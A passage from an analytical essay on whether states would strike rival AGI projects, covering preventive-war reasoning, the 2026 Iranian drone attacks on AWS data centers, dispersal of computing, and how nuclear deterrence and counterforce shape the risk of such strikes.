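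Patell and Guest point out that a state might expect even an overwhelming American advantage to be temporary, either because it would eventually catch up in AI or because it would gain strength in other areas. A state that expected this would have much less reason to risk a war, because it would only need to avoid an irreversible loss while it was weak.

### What makes preventive attack more likely

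Burdette and Demelash ask what governments would do if they accepted much of this argument. They consider the political consequences if rapid progress toward AGI continues, without assessing whether it will. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework from the later version of the study.

The variables are the kind of power shift that leaders expect, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. The expected conflict can be a war or, much as Fearon argued, excessive demands that the rival makes once it is stronger. Effectiveness and cost play the same role as in the earlier strike rule. Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks harder by dispersing and hardening data centers and building spare ones, so that AGI development does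 not depend on a few fragile sites.

They conclude that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to take a desperate risk.

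Rendall and colleagues' low estimate of the chance of war makes sense given how many beliefs would have to coincide. In the case they consider most dangerous, leaders believe that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, that this will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that force can prevent it without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Two nuclear powers would find the last of these especially hard to believe. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, the researchers add, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way in the rival's laboratories, and they compare the risks leaders might then accept to those the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

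Patell and Guest place this study at the low extreme of published views on preventive conflict and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. The two may be closer than they look, because this study's low estimate is for war, while Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly concerned with sabotage. A government could think war unlikely and still expect its rival to attack its AI projects with malicious software.

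A RAND exercise offers slight support for the idea that expectations of a first-mover advantage matter. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants to recommend US government responses to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. However, an aggressive response need not involve a military strike, and participants did not face real retaliation. The exercise provides little evidence of how strong this belief would have to be before a government used force.

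### Preserving a monopoly and preventing one

The same four variables could explain why Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The rival doesn't have AGI yet, the project might fail, and the expected military benefits might never appear. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and has seen what it can do. It may also know which signs show that a rival is getting close. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which contains the summary of another RAND analysis, notes that uncertainty about AGI can make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. The same uncertainty can discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or near the danger is.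 This uncertainty probably affects the state without AGI more.

The state with AGI may also expect an attack to be more likely to succeed and to bring it less harm. It could use AGI to plan the operation, defend its own networks and perhaps weaken any retaliation. The state that is behind lacks this help, and its target may be about to become much stronger. It can also try to steal the technology instead of attacking, but theft doesn't help a state that wants to keep others from having AGI.

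The size of the stakes suggests that a government has more reason to strike to prevent a foreign monopoly on AGI than to preserve its own. A government about to face a foreign monopoly may fear for its survival, while one about to lose its own faces, at worst, a rival with similar technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. A monopoly also doesn't necessarily lead to a strike. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and never attacked the Soviet bomb program, though one case involving a different technology is not conclusive.

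The strike rule in the previous section makes it possible to set these considerations against each other. Suppose each side thinks a strike has a 50% chance of working and would directly cost 2, and that retaliation would cost 300. The state without AGI puts the harm it wants to avert at 400 but gives the danger only a 20% chance of being real, so the expected benefit of striking is 40. The state with AGI is 90% sure of the danger but puts the harm at 100, so its expected benefit is 45. The figures are invented, and everything then depends on retaliation:

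| Leader's belief | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has AGI, 10% chance of retaliation | 45 | 32 | Yes |
| Has AGI, 30% chance of retaliation | 45 | 92 | No |
| Lacks AGI, 30% chance of retaliation | 40 | 92 | No |
| Lacks AGI, 10% chance of retaliation | 40 | 32 | Yes |
| Lacks AGI, 30% chance of retaliation, but 50% sure of the danger | 100 | 92 | Yes |

With these numbers, the two states make the same choice if they see the same chance of retaliation. The state with AGI is more likely to attack only if it thinks it is safer from retaliation than the other state is. The last row shows how the state that is behind could become the more likely attacker. If it becomes convinced that the danger is real, it may attack even though it expects retaliation to be fairly likely, because it has more to lose.

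A leading state has reason to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly mainly when it has a large advantage now but expects progress to level off, so that rivals can catch up. If AI improves itself without limit, the leader will be far ahead by the time a rival reaches AGI, and the rival's arrival will change little. Burdette and Demelash's finding is therefore more convincing for a world in which AGI is powerful but does not quickly lead to something far stronger. A state that already had a crushing advantage could also choose cyberattacks or threats over open war.

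### What a lead of months could mean

Aschenbrenner argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". At an ordinary pace of progress, though, a gap of months between American and Chinese models is probably too small to fight over. If American developers are six months ahead, Chinese developers will reach today's American level in half a year, which gives neither side long to exploit the difference.

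If American developers reach AGI six months before China and their research then speeds up tenfold, they would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace before China gets there. If Chinese research then sped up just as much, the gap would stop growing, and China could cover those five years' worth of progress in another six months. With a hundredfold speedup, the American lead would be fifty years' worth of progress. In both cases the lead would still be six months in calendar time, but its military significance might be completely different from that of a six-month lead at the old pace.

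Comparisons of today's models cannot settle whether a rival has reason to attack. They mostly cover released models, and a laboratory may be holding back a better one. A test on which the best models score close to 100% also can't show how far apart they are. Rendall and colleagues argue more broadly that AI capabilities cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that attempts to assess them are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead and whether the lead matters.

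Patell and Guest note that the United States has several advantages in AI development and that a small initial lead might compound. IAPS says China has less computing power and suggests that Chinese developers who doubt today's methods may turn to designs that need less of it. If existing methods do lead to superintelligence, those developers could be behind on the approach that worked. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If it is not racing, the gap between the two countries is more likely to widen, but Chinese leaders may also be less afraid of that.

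Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run, limit this kind of lead. If the best open-weight model is some months behind the best closed one, any state with enough chips to run it is at most that far behind. But having the model doesn't give a state the data, chips and experience needed to train its successor. The limit also disappears if developers stop publishing their best models, which they might well do just when a model begins to look militarily important.

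Even a lead worth five years of research would not be enough by itself to defeat a major power. If a new weapon took three years to build in useful numbers, and both countries built at the same speed, a leader that started six months before its rival would have the weapon six months sooner. The rival could use much of those three years to steal the design or prepare a defense. Cyberweapons are the main exception to this delay because they need no factories, so a state that feared a sudden disabling attack could not count on having years to prepare.

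For a state six months behind, the decision to strike would depend on whether the leader could do something irreversible in that time, such as disarming its rival or shutting down the rival's AI program for good. If not, waiting and catching up is much safer. A state that believes the leader could do so has a motive to strike while the measured gap is still small, because at ten times the normal pace, the leader would make twenty months of ordinary progress during a two-month delay in noticing the explosion. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the collection that includes Fearon's and Mueller's chapters, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. A frightened government would have the most time to launch a preventive attack during that period, though it would also have the least evidence that one was needed.

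## What a strike on data centers could achieve

A government that has decided it must stop a rival's AI project still has to judge whether bombing data centers would work. In the earlier strike rule, q was the chance that an attack succeeds, but an attack can succeed to different degrees. It might destroy a building without interrupting the training run that mattered. It might interrupt that run and delay the rival by a few weeks, or set the whole program back by a year. To end the program, the attacker would have to destroy the rival's ability to start again, or attack each time the rival tried.

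*Against racing to AGI* finds it plausible that sabotage or a missile strike would halt work in a particular data center almost at once, but implausible that such attacks could halt AI progress permanently. Even if a satellite photograph shows that a data center has been destroyed, it is poor evidence of how much time the rival has lost.

### What survives the loss of a building

Hardware fails often in a large training run, so developers regularly save copies of the partly trained weights, known as checkpoints. If a recent checkpoint is stored at another site, the developer loses only the training done since then, perhaps a few hours or days. The developer then has to find enough chips elsewhere, move the training data and adapt the software to a different cluster, which might take weeks. If the only checkpoints were in the destroyed building, the whole run is lost. An attacker is unlikely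 to know in advance whether a recent checkpoint is stored elsewhere.

The methods behind the model also survive a strike. Researchers mostly work in offices away from the data centers, and a company can keep copies of its code anywhere. A team that already knows which experiments failed does not have to repeat them, so its second attempt at a model should go faster than its first.

Chip factories would keep running after a strike on data centers, but countries differ in their access to the chips. American companies can buy the most advanced AI chips. Chinese companies face US export controls and rely partly on domestic chips, so they might take longer to replace the chips they lost.

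A developer can also rent computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. The rented computers may be abroad. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, a large computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. To cut a rival off from computers in a third country, an attacker would have to bomb that country or persuade it to stop renting them out.

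### How concentrated AI computing is

The largest AI data center in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from visible cooling equipment and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

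Each of these enormous buildings holds a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which would make New Carlisle's share about 5% at most. It also estimates that the 86 sites in its database hold 44% of the world's AI compute, an average of roughly half a percent each. Much of the rest is in smaller data centers that are harder to find. An intelligence agency would presumably find more of them than a research group working from satellite images and building permits, but probably not all.

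A single company may depend on one site far more than its country does. Destroying that site could badly hurt the company while leaving its competitors untouched. The attacker might also misjudge what the site was for. Epoch AI points out that a whole data center is not necessarily devoted to one training run. Many of its chips may be used to answer customers' questions.

Less is public about China's data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If most Chinese sites are that size or smaller, an attacker would have to hit many of them to remove much computing power. But China also seems to have less computing power in total, so each site could still hold a significant share of it.

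Companies have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, and the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site 14 months from now would have four times the capacity of today's largest.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded the next day by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that the attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, took place during this barrage. Drones directly struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near a third in Bahrain.

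AWS divides each of its regions into at least three physically separate zones so that one can fail without stopping the others. Iranian drone strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute, which described the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Fortune*, 2026).

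In the first days the disruption looked limited, and AWS reported progress toward recovery. But drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again that month (W.Media, *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026), and a second Bahrain site was damaged in April. At the end of April, AWS expected recovery to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company with customers in both regions. In September, AWS acknowledged that some customers' data was permanently lost (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). In late October, almost eight months after the first attack, AWS had still not restored services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. It planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

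The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers seem to have affected little computing equipment, at least at first. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, citing an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider, reports that 14 server racks were out of service and five more were affected at the UAE site with the worst structural damage. But before customers could return, AWS had to repair the building, its power supply and its cooling, and dry out the rooms.

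Customers who could move their systems did much better. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, transferred its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. This suggests that the location of an AI developer's backups could matter more than the strength of its data center's walls. A developer with checkpoints and spare chips on another continent could also move its work, although a frontier training run needs far more spare chips than an app does.

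Iran claimed responsibility and said it had targeted Amazon facilities that supported American military activity, according to *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* likewise calls the strikes retaliation against infrastructure linked to foreign forces. Later threats were aimed more directly at AI. In late March the Revolutionary Guards listed 18 companies as potential targets, including the Emirati AI firm G42, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and firms in the region against giving resources to AI or data companies "aiding invasions". He was objecting to what these companies were doing in the war rather than to what their future models might make possible.

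The March attacks were therefore wartime retaliation, and nothing in Iran's stated reasons suggests that it was trying to prevent AI development. Cloud sites that served banks and delivery apps would also have been odd targets for that purpose.

The attacks show that fairly simple weapons can put a large commercial data center out of action for months. They are much weaker evidence of how a frontier training site deep inside the United States or China would fare, because the Gulf sites were within easy reach of Iran. AWS also had to make repairs under renewed attack and with the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping, so the outage is a poor guide to how long rebuilding would take in peacetime.

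The Iranian attackers, or at least Iran's press, may also have overrated the results. ABNA claimed that work on the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus that includes Stargate UAE had stopped completely. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* found instead that officials were redesigning the campus and that its first phase would go ahead with some added protection. A government that believed ABNA's version would overestimate what a few drones can achieve.

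The attacks set a precedent more for wars already under way than for peacetime. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, from Mehr News, another Iranian agency, argues that a data center serving both the economy and military purposes no longer has the immunity of a civilian facility. Other states at war may well adopt that argument, but it does little to justify a preventive strike on a training site over what a model might do later.

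There are at least two reasons why the logic of striking data centers abroad may not extend to the United States, although Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, sees none. American territory is much harder for most adversaries to reach, and a peacetime attack on it would probably start a war, whereas Iran was already fighting one when it struck. Like other wartime strikes, Iran's are weak evidence of whether fear of retaliation would hold a government back in peacetime.

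### Dispersal, distributed training and burial

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centers are "soft targets", large industrial structures that anyone can find on Google Maps. After the attacks, Emirati officials began to reconsider putting 5 gigawatts of data centers in one place. Four of Reuters' six anonymous sources said the project would likely become a network of sites across the country. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect cost or schedule.

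If a country splits a gigawatt of chips equally among ten sites, destroying one removes 10% of the computing power. Destroying all ten would take a much larger operation, which is harder to pass off as a limited strike. But the sites have to be far enough apart. AWS's zones are all within 100 kilometers of each other, close enough that attacks on a single day disabled two of them. Ten sites also need ten sets of guards, power connections and cooling systems.

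Dispersing a training run slows it mainly because the sites have to exchange data. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion weights and send two bytes per weight, or two terabytes in total, at each exchange. Over a link that carries one terabit per second, this takes 16 seconds. If the sites exchange results after every ten-second training step, they spend more time waiting than computing. If they exchange results every hundred steps, they wait for less than 2% of the time, but their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the run may need more steps to reach the same quality. These figures are illustrative, and engineers have ways to shrink the data or send it while the chips keep working. *Guerre en Iran*, an article in the French technology publication Clubic, concludes that dispersal often gives less useful performance and longer training for the same money.

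With this arrangement, known as distributed training, a run could continue more slowly after an attack on one site if the other sites hold full copies of the model. The developer pays for that protection throughout the run, even if nobody attacks, so a company racing its competitors has little reason to choose it unless its government requires it or shares the cost.

Building data centers underground would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as a standard one and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, but they give no source for these figures. They add that cooling would be difficult, that expanding the site tenfold later would be nearly impossible, and that a rival could sabotage the project during the long construction. The delay may be the worst drawback. If the record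 for computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold in two years. An underground site that opened two years late would be well protected but far too small to compete.

Burial makes more sense for things that take up little space. Emirati officials are considering mountain sites for their most sensitive data, such as military data. An AI developer could keep checkpoints and code underground at a tiny fraction of the cost of burying its chips. This would preserve most of what the developer had learned, though it would not protect the training run itself from a strike.

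Cheaper defenses, such as nets and jamming equipment, are meant for drones and would do nothing against the hypersonic missiles that worry Hendrycks and colleagues. Even modest defenses reduce a data center's profits. Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has nevertheless generally continued, although boards have become more cautious about new commitments, according to a consultant EnterpriseAM interviewed. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to put geographic dispersion first and to treat data centers as critical infrastructure. A rival might find such measures either reassuring or alarming.

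### When better algorithms replace lost chips

*Against racing to AGI* argues that attacks on large clusters would slow AI rather than stop it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. As algorithms, chips and distributed training improve, a developer will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without a giant data center.

Automated research could shorten the delay a strike causes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if a country that had agreed to scale back AI still had systems able to automate AI research, the time it needed to resume "may be very short, even given limited compute". A country recovering from an attack would be in a similar position. If copies of a model that can do AI research already existed in several places, the country could run it on the surviving chips to look for more efficient methods, though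 more slowly than before. A strike may therefore achieve least against rivals that already have such models, which are the rivals an attacker would fear most.

More efficient algorithms can also help the attacker. Its data centers are still intact, so if its researchers make or steal the same discoveries, it can apply them to far more chips than the victim can. A strike might therefore protect the attacker's lead for longer than it keeps the rival below any particular level of capability. That would be more useful to a government trying to win the race than to one trying to ensure that nobody builds a superintelligence.

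### An illustrative delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of computing power and adds five a month, and a strike removes 30. Removing that much would take a campaign against many sites, because even the largest site holds only a small share of the total.

With fast rebuilding, the country keeps adding five units a month and is back at 100 six months after the strike. With slow rebuilding, shortages or further attacks keep it from adding any for a year. It then adds 2.5 a month and is back at 100 two years after the strike. The table shows how long the strike would delay a project that was ready to begin on the day of the attack.

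| What the project needs | Fast rebuilding | Slow rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units | About a month, to move | About a month, to move |
| 100 units | 6 months | 24 months |
| 100 units at first, halving every year as algorithms improve | About 3 months | About 6 months |

In the top row, the 70 surviving units are enough if the government or the market can take them from other users. Leaders who regard the project as vital to national survival would probably manage that. The middle row is close to the worst case for the victim, since no real project uses every AI chip in a country. In the bottom row's slow case, better algorithms cut the delay from two years to six months even before the country replaces any chips.

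A delay is usually worth less to the attacker than an end to the program. In the first example of the strike rule, a leader could accept a chance of retaliation of up to 60% if retaliation would cause a harm of 30. If the strike only delays the program, and so averts a harm of 10 instead of 40, the highest acceptable chance falls to 10%. If retaliation would cause a harm of 1,000, it falls from 1.8% to 0.3%. A leader who wrongly assumes that destroying the data centers will end the program will therefore accept far too much risk.

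Sometimes a short delay is all the attacker needs. A state that is six months behind catches up if its strike delays the leader by six months, and during an intelligence explosion that could decide which of them gets the advantage. But this works only if the attacker's own data centers survive the leader's retaliation.

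## Whether nuclear retaliation protects a rival's data centers

The United States and China could each answer an attack on their data centers with nuclear weapons, but it is much harder to believe that either would. When the retaliation is nuclear, r, the chance of retaliation in the earlier strike rule, combines two beliefs:

r = s × u

s is the chance that enough of the rival's nuclear forces would survive to do unacceptable damage, and u is the chance that its leaders would then use them over a data center.

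### Survival and resolve

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, treats survival as the core question and the will to retaliate as dependent on it. It adds that a state may find it hard to demonstrate that will when the attack it wants to deter does not threaten its existence. Losing a few data centers would usually not threaten a state's existence.

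With the earlier numbers, a leader could accept at most a 1.8% chance of losing many cities. If he puts u at 1%, he will strike even if he is certain that every enemy missile would survive. If he puts u at 20%, he will strike only if he puts s below 9%. If he is sure that the rival would respond, s has to be below 1.8%. Believing that the rival's arsenal is weak can therefore change his decision only if he puts u above 1.8%. The higher he puts u, the more completely he must expect to disarm the rival before he will strike.

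The vulnerability of the rival's missiles helps the attacker only if the attacker is prepared to strike the missiles as well as the data centers, or if the rival doesn't retaliate because it fears losing the missiles. Attacking the missiles would turn a limited strike into an attempt to win a nuclear war.

### Limited strikes between nuclear powers

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Moscow had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic assets could provoke a nuclear response. Russia still had thousands of warheads and many other ways to deliver them, so Ukraine must have been relying on Russian restraint. But Ukraine had already been at war for more than three years and had less to lose than a government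 at peace. The raid therefore proves that a large arsenal can fail to deter a limited strike, but not that it usually fails to.

Strategists call the general problem the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. If two states would both be destroyed in a nuclear war, neither can credibly threaten to start one over a lesser dispute. Each may then feel safer starting a smaller conflict, so stability at the nuclear level can produce instability below it. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, and the two countries fought a limited war. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes the paradox among the Cold War ideas that remain useful for thinking about AI.

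The paradox also helps the victim. If neither side would use nuclear weapons over a data center, the victim can fire conventional missiles at the attacker's data centers without much fear of a nuclear reply. A secure nuclear arsenal may therefore protect data centers indirectly, by making non-nuclear retaliation safer for their owner.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) argues that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A data center in Indiana falls between these cases. Bombing it would be an attack on American soil, but the attacker would not be trying to occupy the country or overthrow its government. A threat of nuclear retaliation would be much less credible for an American company's data center in the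 Gulf.

The chance of nuclear retaliation also depends on the size of the attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that nuclear arsenals may do much to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, and that crippling the American AI sector would take more than a few strikes with low casualties. Even the largest data center has at most about 5% of the world's AI compute, so an attack small enough to make a nuclear response implausible might achieve very little. To set its rival back by a year, an attacker has to strike many sites and accept a higher risk of retaliation. The benefits and the chance of retaliation therefore need to be estimated for the same attack.

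A government can try to make its threats more believable by announcing exactly what would provoke retaliation. Mueller warns that an opponent may also learn from a precise red line how far it can safely go. He also mentions placing likely targets near civilian populations, so that a strike would kill more people and make escalation more likely. The threat of retaliation may therefore protect a data center near a city better than one in a desert, at considerable risk to the people living nearby.

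### How a small strike could become a nuclear war

Leaders can frighten an opponent without threatening a deliberate nuclear attack, by taking steps that make nuclear war more likely, such as moving forces or firing back. The opponent must then consider whether anyone will be able to stop the escalation. Fearon compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which the side willing to run the greater risk can win. In a nuclear crisis, how much each government cares about the dispute therefore matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces.

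In a crisis over AI, the attacker and the victim might both care a great deal about the outcome, so it is not obvious that either would back down. The attacker would have struck because it feared for its future, and the victim would have lost something it considered vital on its own territory.

The chance of nuclear war can be significant even if no single step seems reckless. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the victim answers with conventional missiles, a 20% chance that the exchange then grows into a larger war, and a 10% chance that this war goes nuclear. The overall chance is then 1%. If nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000, that 1% chance subtracts 10 from the expected value of a strike that was worth only 18 before the leader considered retaliation.

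Missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, such as China's DF-26, make such a chain more likely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 300 DF-26 launchers but assigns them only about 100 nuclear warheads. If the United States attacked the launchers to stop conventional retaliation, it might unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might conclude that it was trying to disarm them. Radar also cannot show which kind of warhead an incoming missile carries, so the country under attack might have to guess.

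The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war will be much harder than most analysts believe. Mueller finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Both can be right, because an attack on data centers would be deliberate, and the danger lies in what the governments do afterward. A leader who assumes that a rival would never choose nuclear war over a building may be right, but may still underestimate the risk that the conflict escalates to nuclear use.

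### What a vulnerable arsenal does to the risk of a strike

If a rival's nuclear forces look easy to destroy, an attacker may expect to suffer less from retaliation. The claim examined here relies on this effect. But the same weakness can make the rival less threatening, because a state that could lose its arsenal in a day would struggle to coerce anyone. It can also push the rival to use its weapons before it loses them.

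The table applies the strike rule with the same direct cost of a strike (2) and chance of success (50%) as before. When the rival's arsenal is vulnerable, the attacker expects to destroy most of it before the rival can launch, so the loss from retaliation falls from 1,000 to 300.

| Leader's belief about the rival | Value of striking before retaliation | Expected cost of retaliation | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
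| Secure arsenal, 5% chance it responds | 18 | 50 | No |
| Vulnerable arsenal, 5% chance it responds | 18 | 15 | Yes |
| Vulnerable, and half as threatening | 8 | 15 | No |
| Vulnerable, and twice as likely to respond because it fears losing its weapons | 18 | 30 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the claim can fail even when leaders accurately judge a rival to be weak. Which effect is largest depends on how long the weakness will last, how complete it is and whether the rival knows about it.

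The reduced danger of striking should matter most when the attacker expects to destroy nearly everything and thinks the opportunity will soon pass. A rival that does not know it is vulnerable is also less likely to have put its forces on alert. The attacker then sees much more danger in waiting than in striking, especially if the rival's AI project might later protect its arsenal.

If the attacker expects to remain able to disarm its rival after the AI project matures, it has less reason to strike now. It can watch the project and act if the danger becomes clearer, or use its advantage to bargain. This reason to wait is weaker for AI than for most technologies, because a superintelligence might end that advantage by helping the rival hide its missiles or find the attacker's.

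Early nuclear use becomes the main danger in a crisis when the rival knows that its nuclear forces are exposed and has reason to expect an attack on them. Bombing its data centers would give it such a reason. The rival might disperse its missiles, let lower-ranking commanders launch them, or decide to fire on warning of an attack. An attacker that anticipates this has a strong incentive not to bomb the data centers. But it could also conclude that it must destroy the nuclear forces at the same time, which would be far more dangerous than bombing only the data centers.

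Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, thinks American nuclear superiority would dissuade some adversaries, but that others, especially major powers, would feel compelled to build up their own forces. He also argues that the temptation to strike first makes crises less stable.

### The dispute over counterforce

For most of the nuclear age, states protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them and building a lot of them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining these methods. Their policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now.

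If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 success rate and about two at the newer rate. Two surviving missiles could still destroy two cities. The calculation also assumes that the defender has not launched its missiles before the warheads arrive.

States can protect their weapons by moving them instead of sheltering them in concrete. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but Lieber and Press think that radar satellites, drones and faster data processing have made such searches easier. They still expect the strongest countries to be able to protect their forces, while weaker countries with smaller arsenals struggle.

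The history of submarine tracking supports part of Lieber and Press's case. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. They trace how American intelligence found Soviet submarines and mobile missiles with underwater listening networks, sensors towed behind ships and intercepted signals. Ross considers the account carefully researched but expects critics to object to how often it describes American capabilities with words such as "likely" and "could have". The physicist Ryan Snyder and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2019) argue in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for saying that American missile submarines have become easier to find.

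The Soviet Union's submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this history in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. Winter-Levy accepted that the United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time, but said it was not good enough for a "splendid first strike", an attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal to prevent retaliation.

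People disagree about how much of a rival's nuclear arsenal an attack must destroy to be worthwhile. Some think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Others think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view known as damage limitation that American policy has long reflected. A leader who holds the second view might see a rival as vulnerable when a leader who holds the first, with the same intelligence, would see it as secure.

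### Whether AI would end mutual vulnerability

AI could help an attacker find a rival's nuclear forces by combining faint traces from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, or by picking out a missile launcher among millions of images that human analysts have no time to examine. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could also produce more precise missiles, which would kill fewer people and so make a first strike more politically acceptable, and better defenses, which would let an attacker tolerate a few mistakes. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he attributes the danger to one side having a large lead in AI over the other.

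Finding all of a rival's nuclear weapons would be very hard even with help from advanced AI. Winter-Levy points out that radar works poorly underwater, that the oceans are getting noisier, and that modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has not disarmed its opponent. The defender can play recordings of submarines to mislead sensors. On land, it can cover roads with netting or build decoy launchers, neither of which requires advanced AI.

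Missile defense would have to stop any missiles the first strike missed. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, a defense against land-based missiles from Russia or China has less than 30 minutes to find hundreds of them, predict where they are going and destroy them. Decoys often cost much less than the interceptors wasted on them. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's arsenal but not one the size of Russia's.

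A state could also try to prevent retaliation by attacking the systems that carry launch orders. Winter-Levy is least certain about this approach, because AI may greatly improve cyberattacks and outsiders know little about the networks involved. He thinks such an attack might mainly give the attacker more time to find the weapons. Even if it fully succeeded, it might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to respond if Britain has been destroyed.

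An attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation. Fearon argues that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and that even a superintelligent AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success without real tests. If a plan had 100 steps that all had to work, and each had an independent 99.9% chance of working, the plan's chance of success would be about 90%. With 1,000 such steps, it would fall to about 37%.

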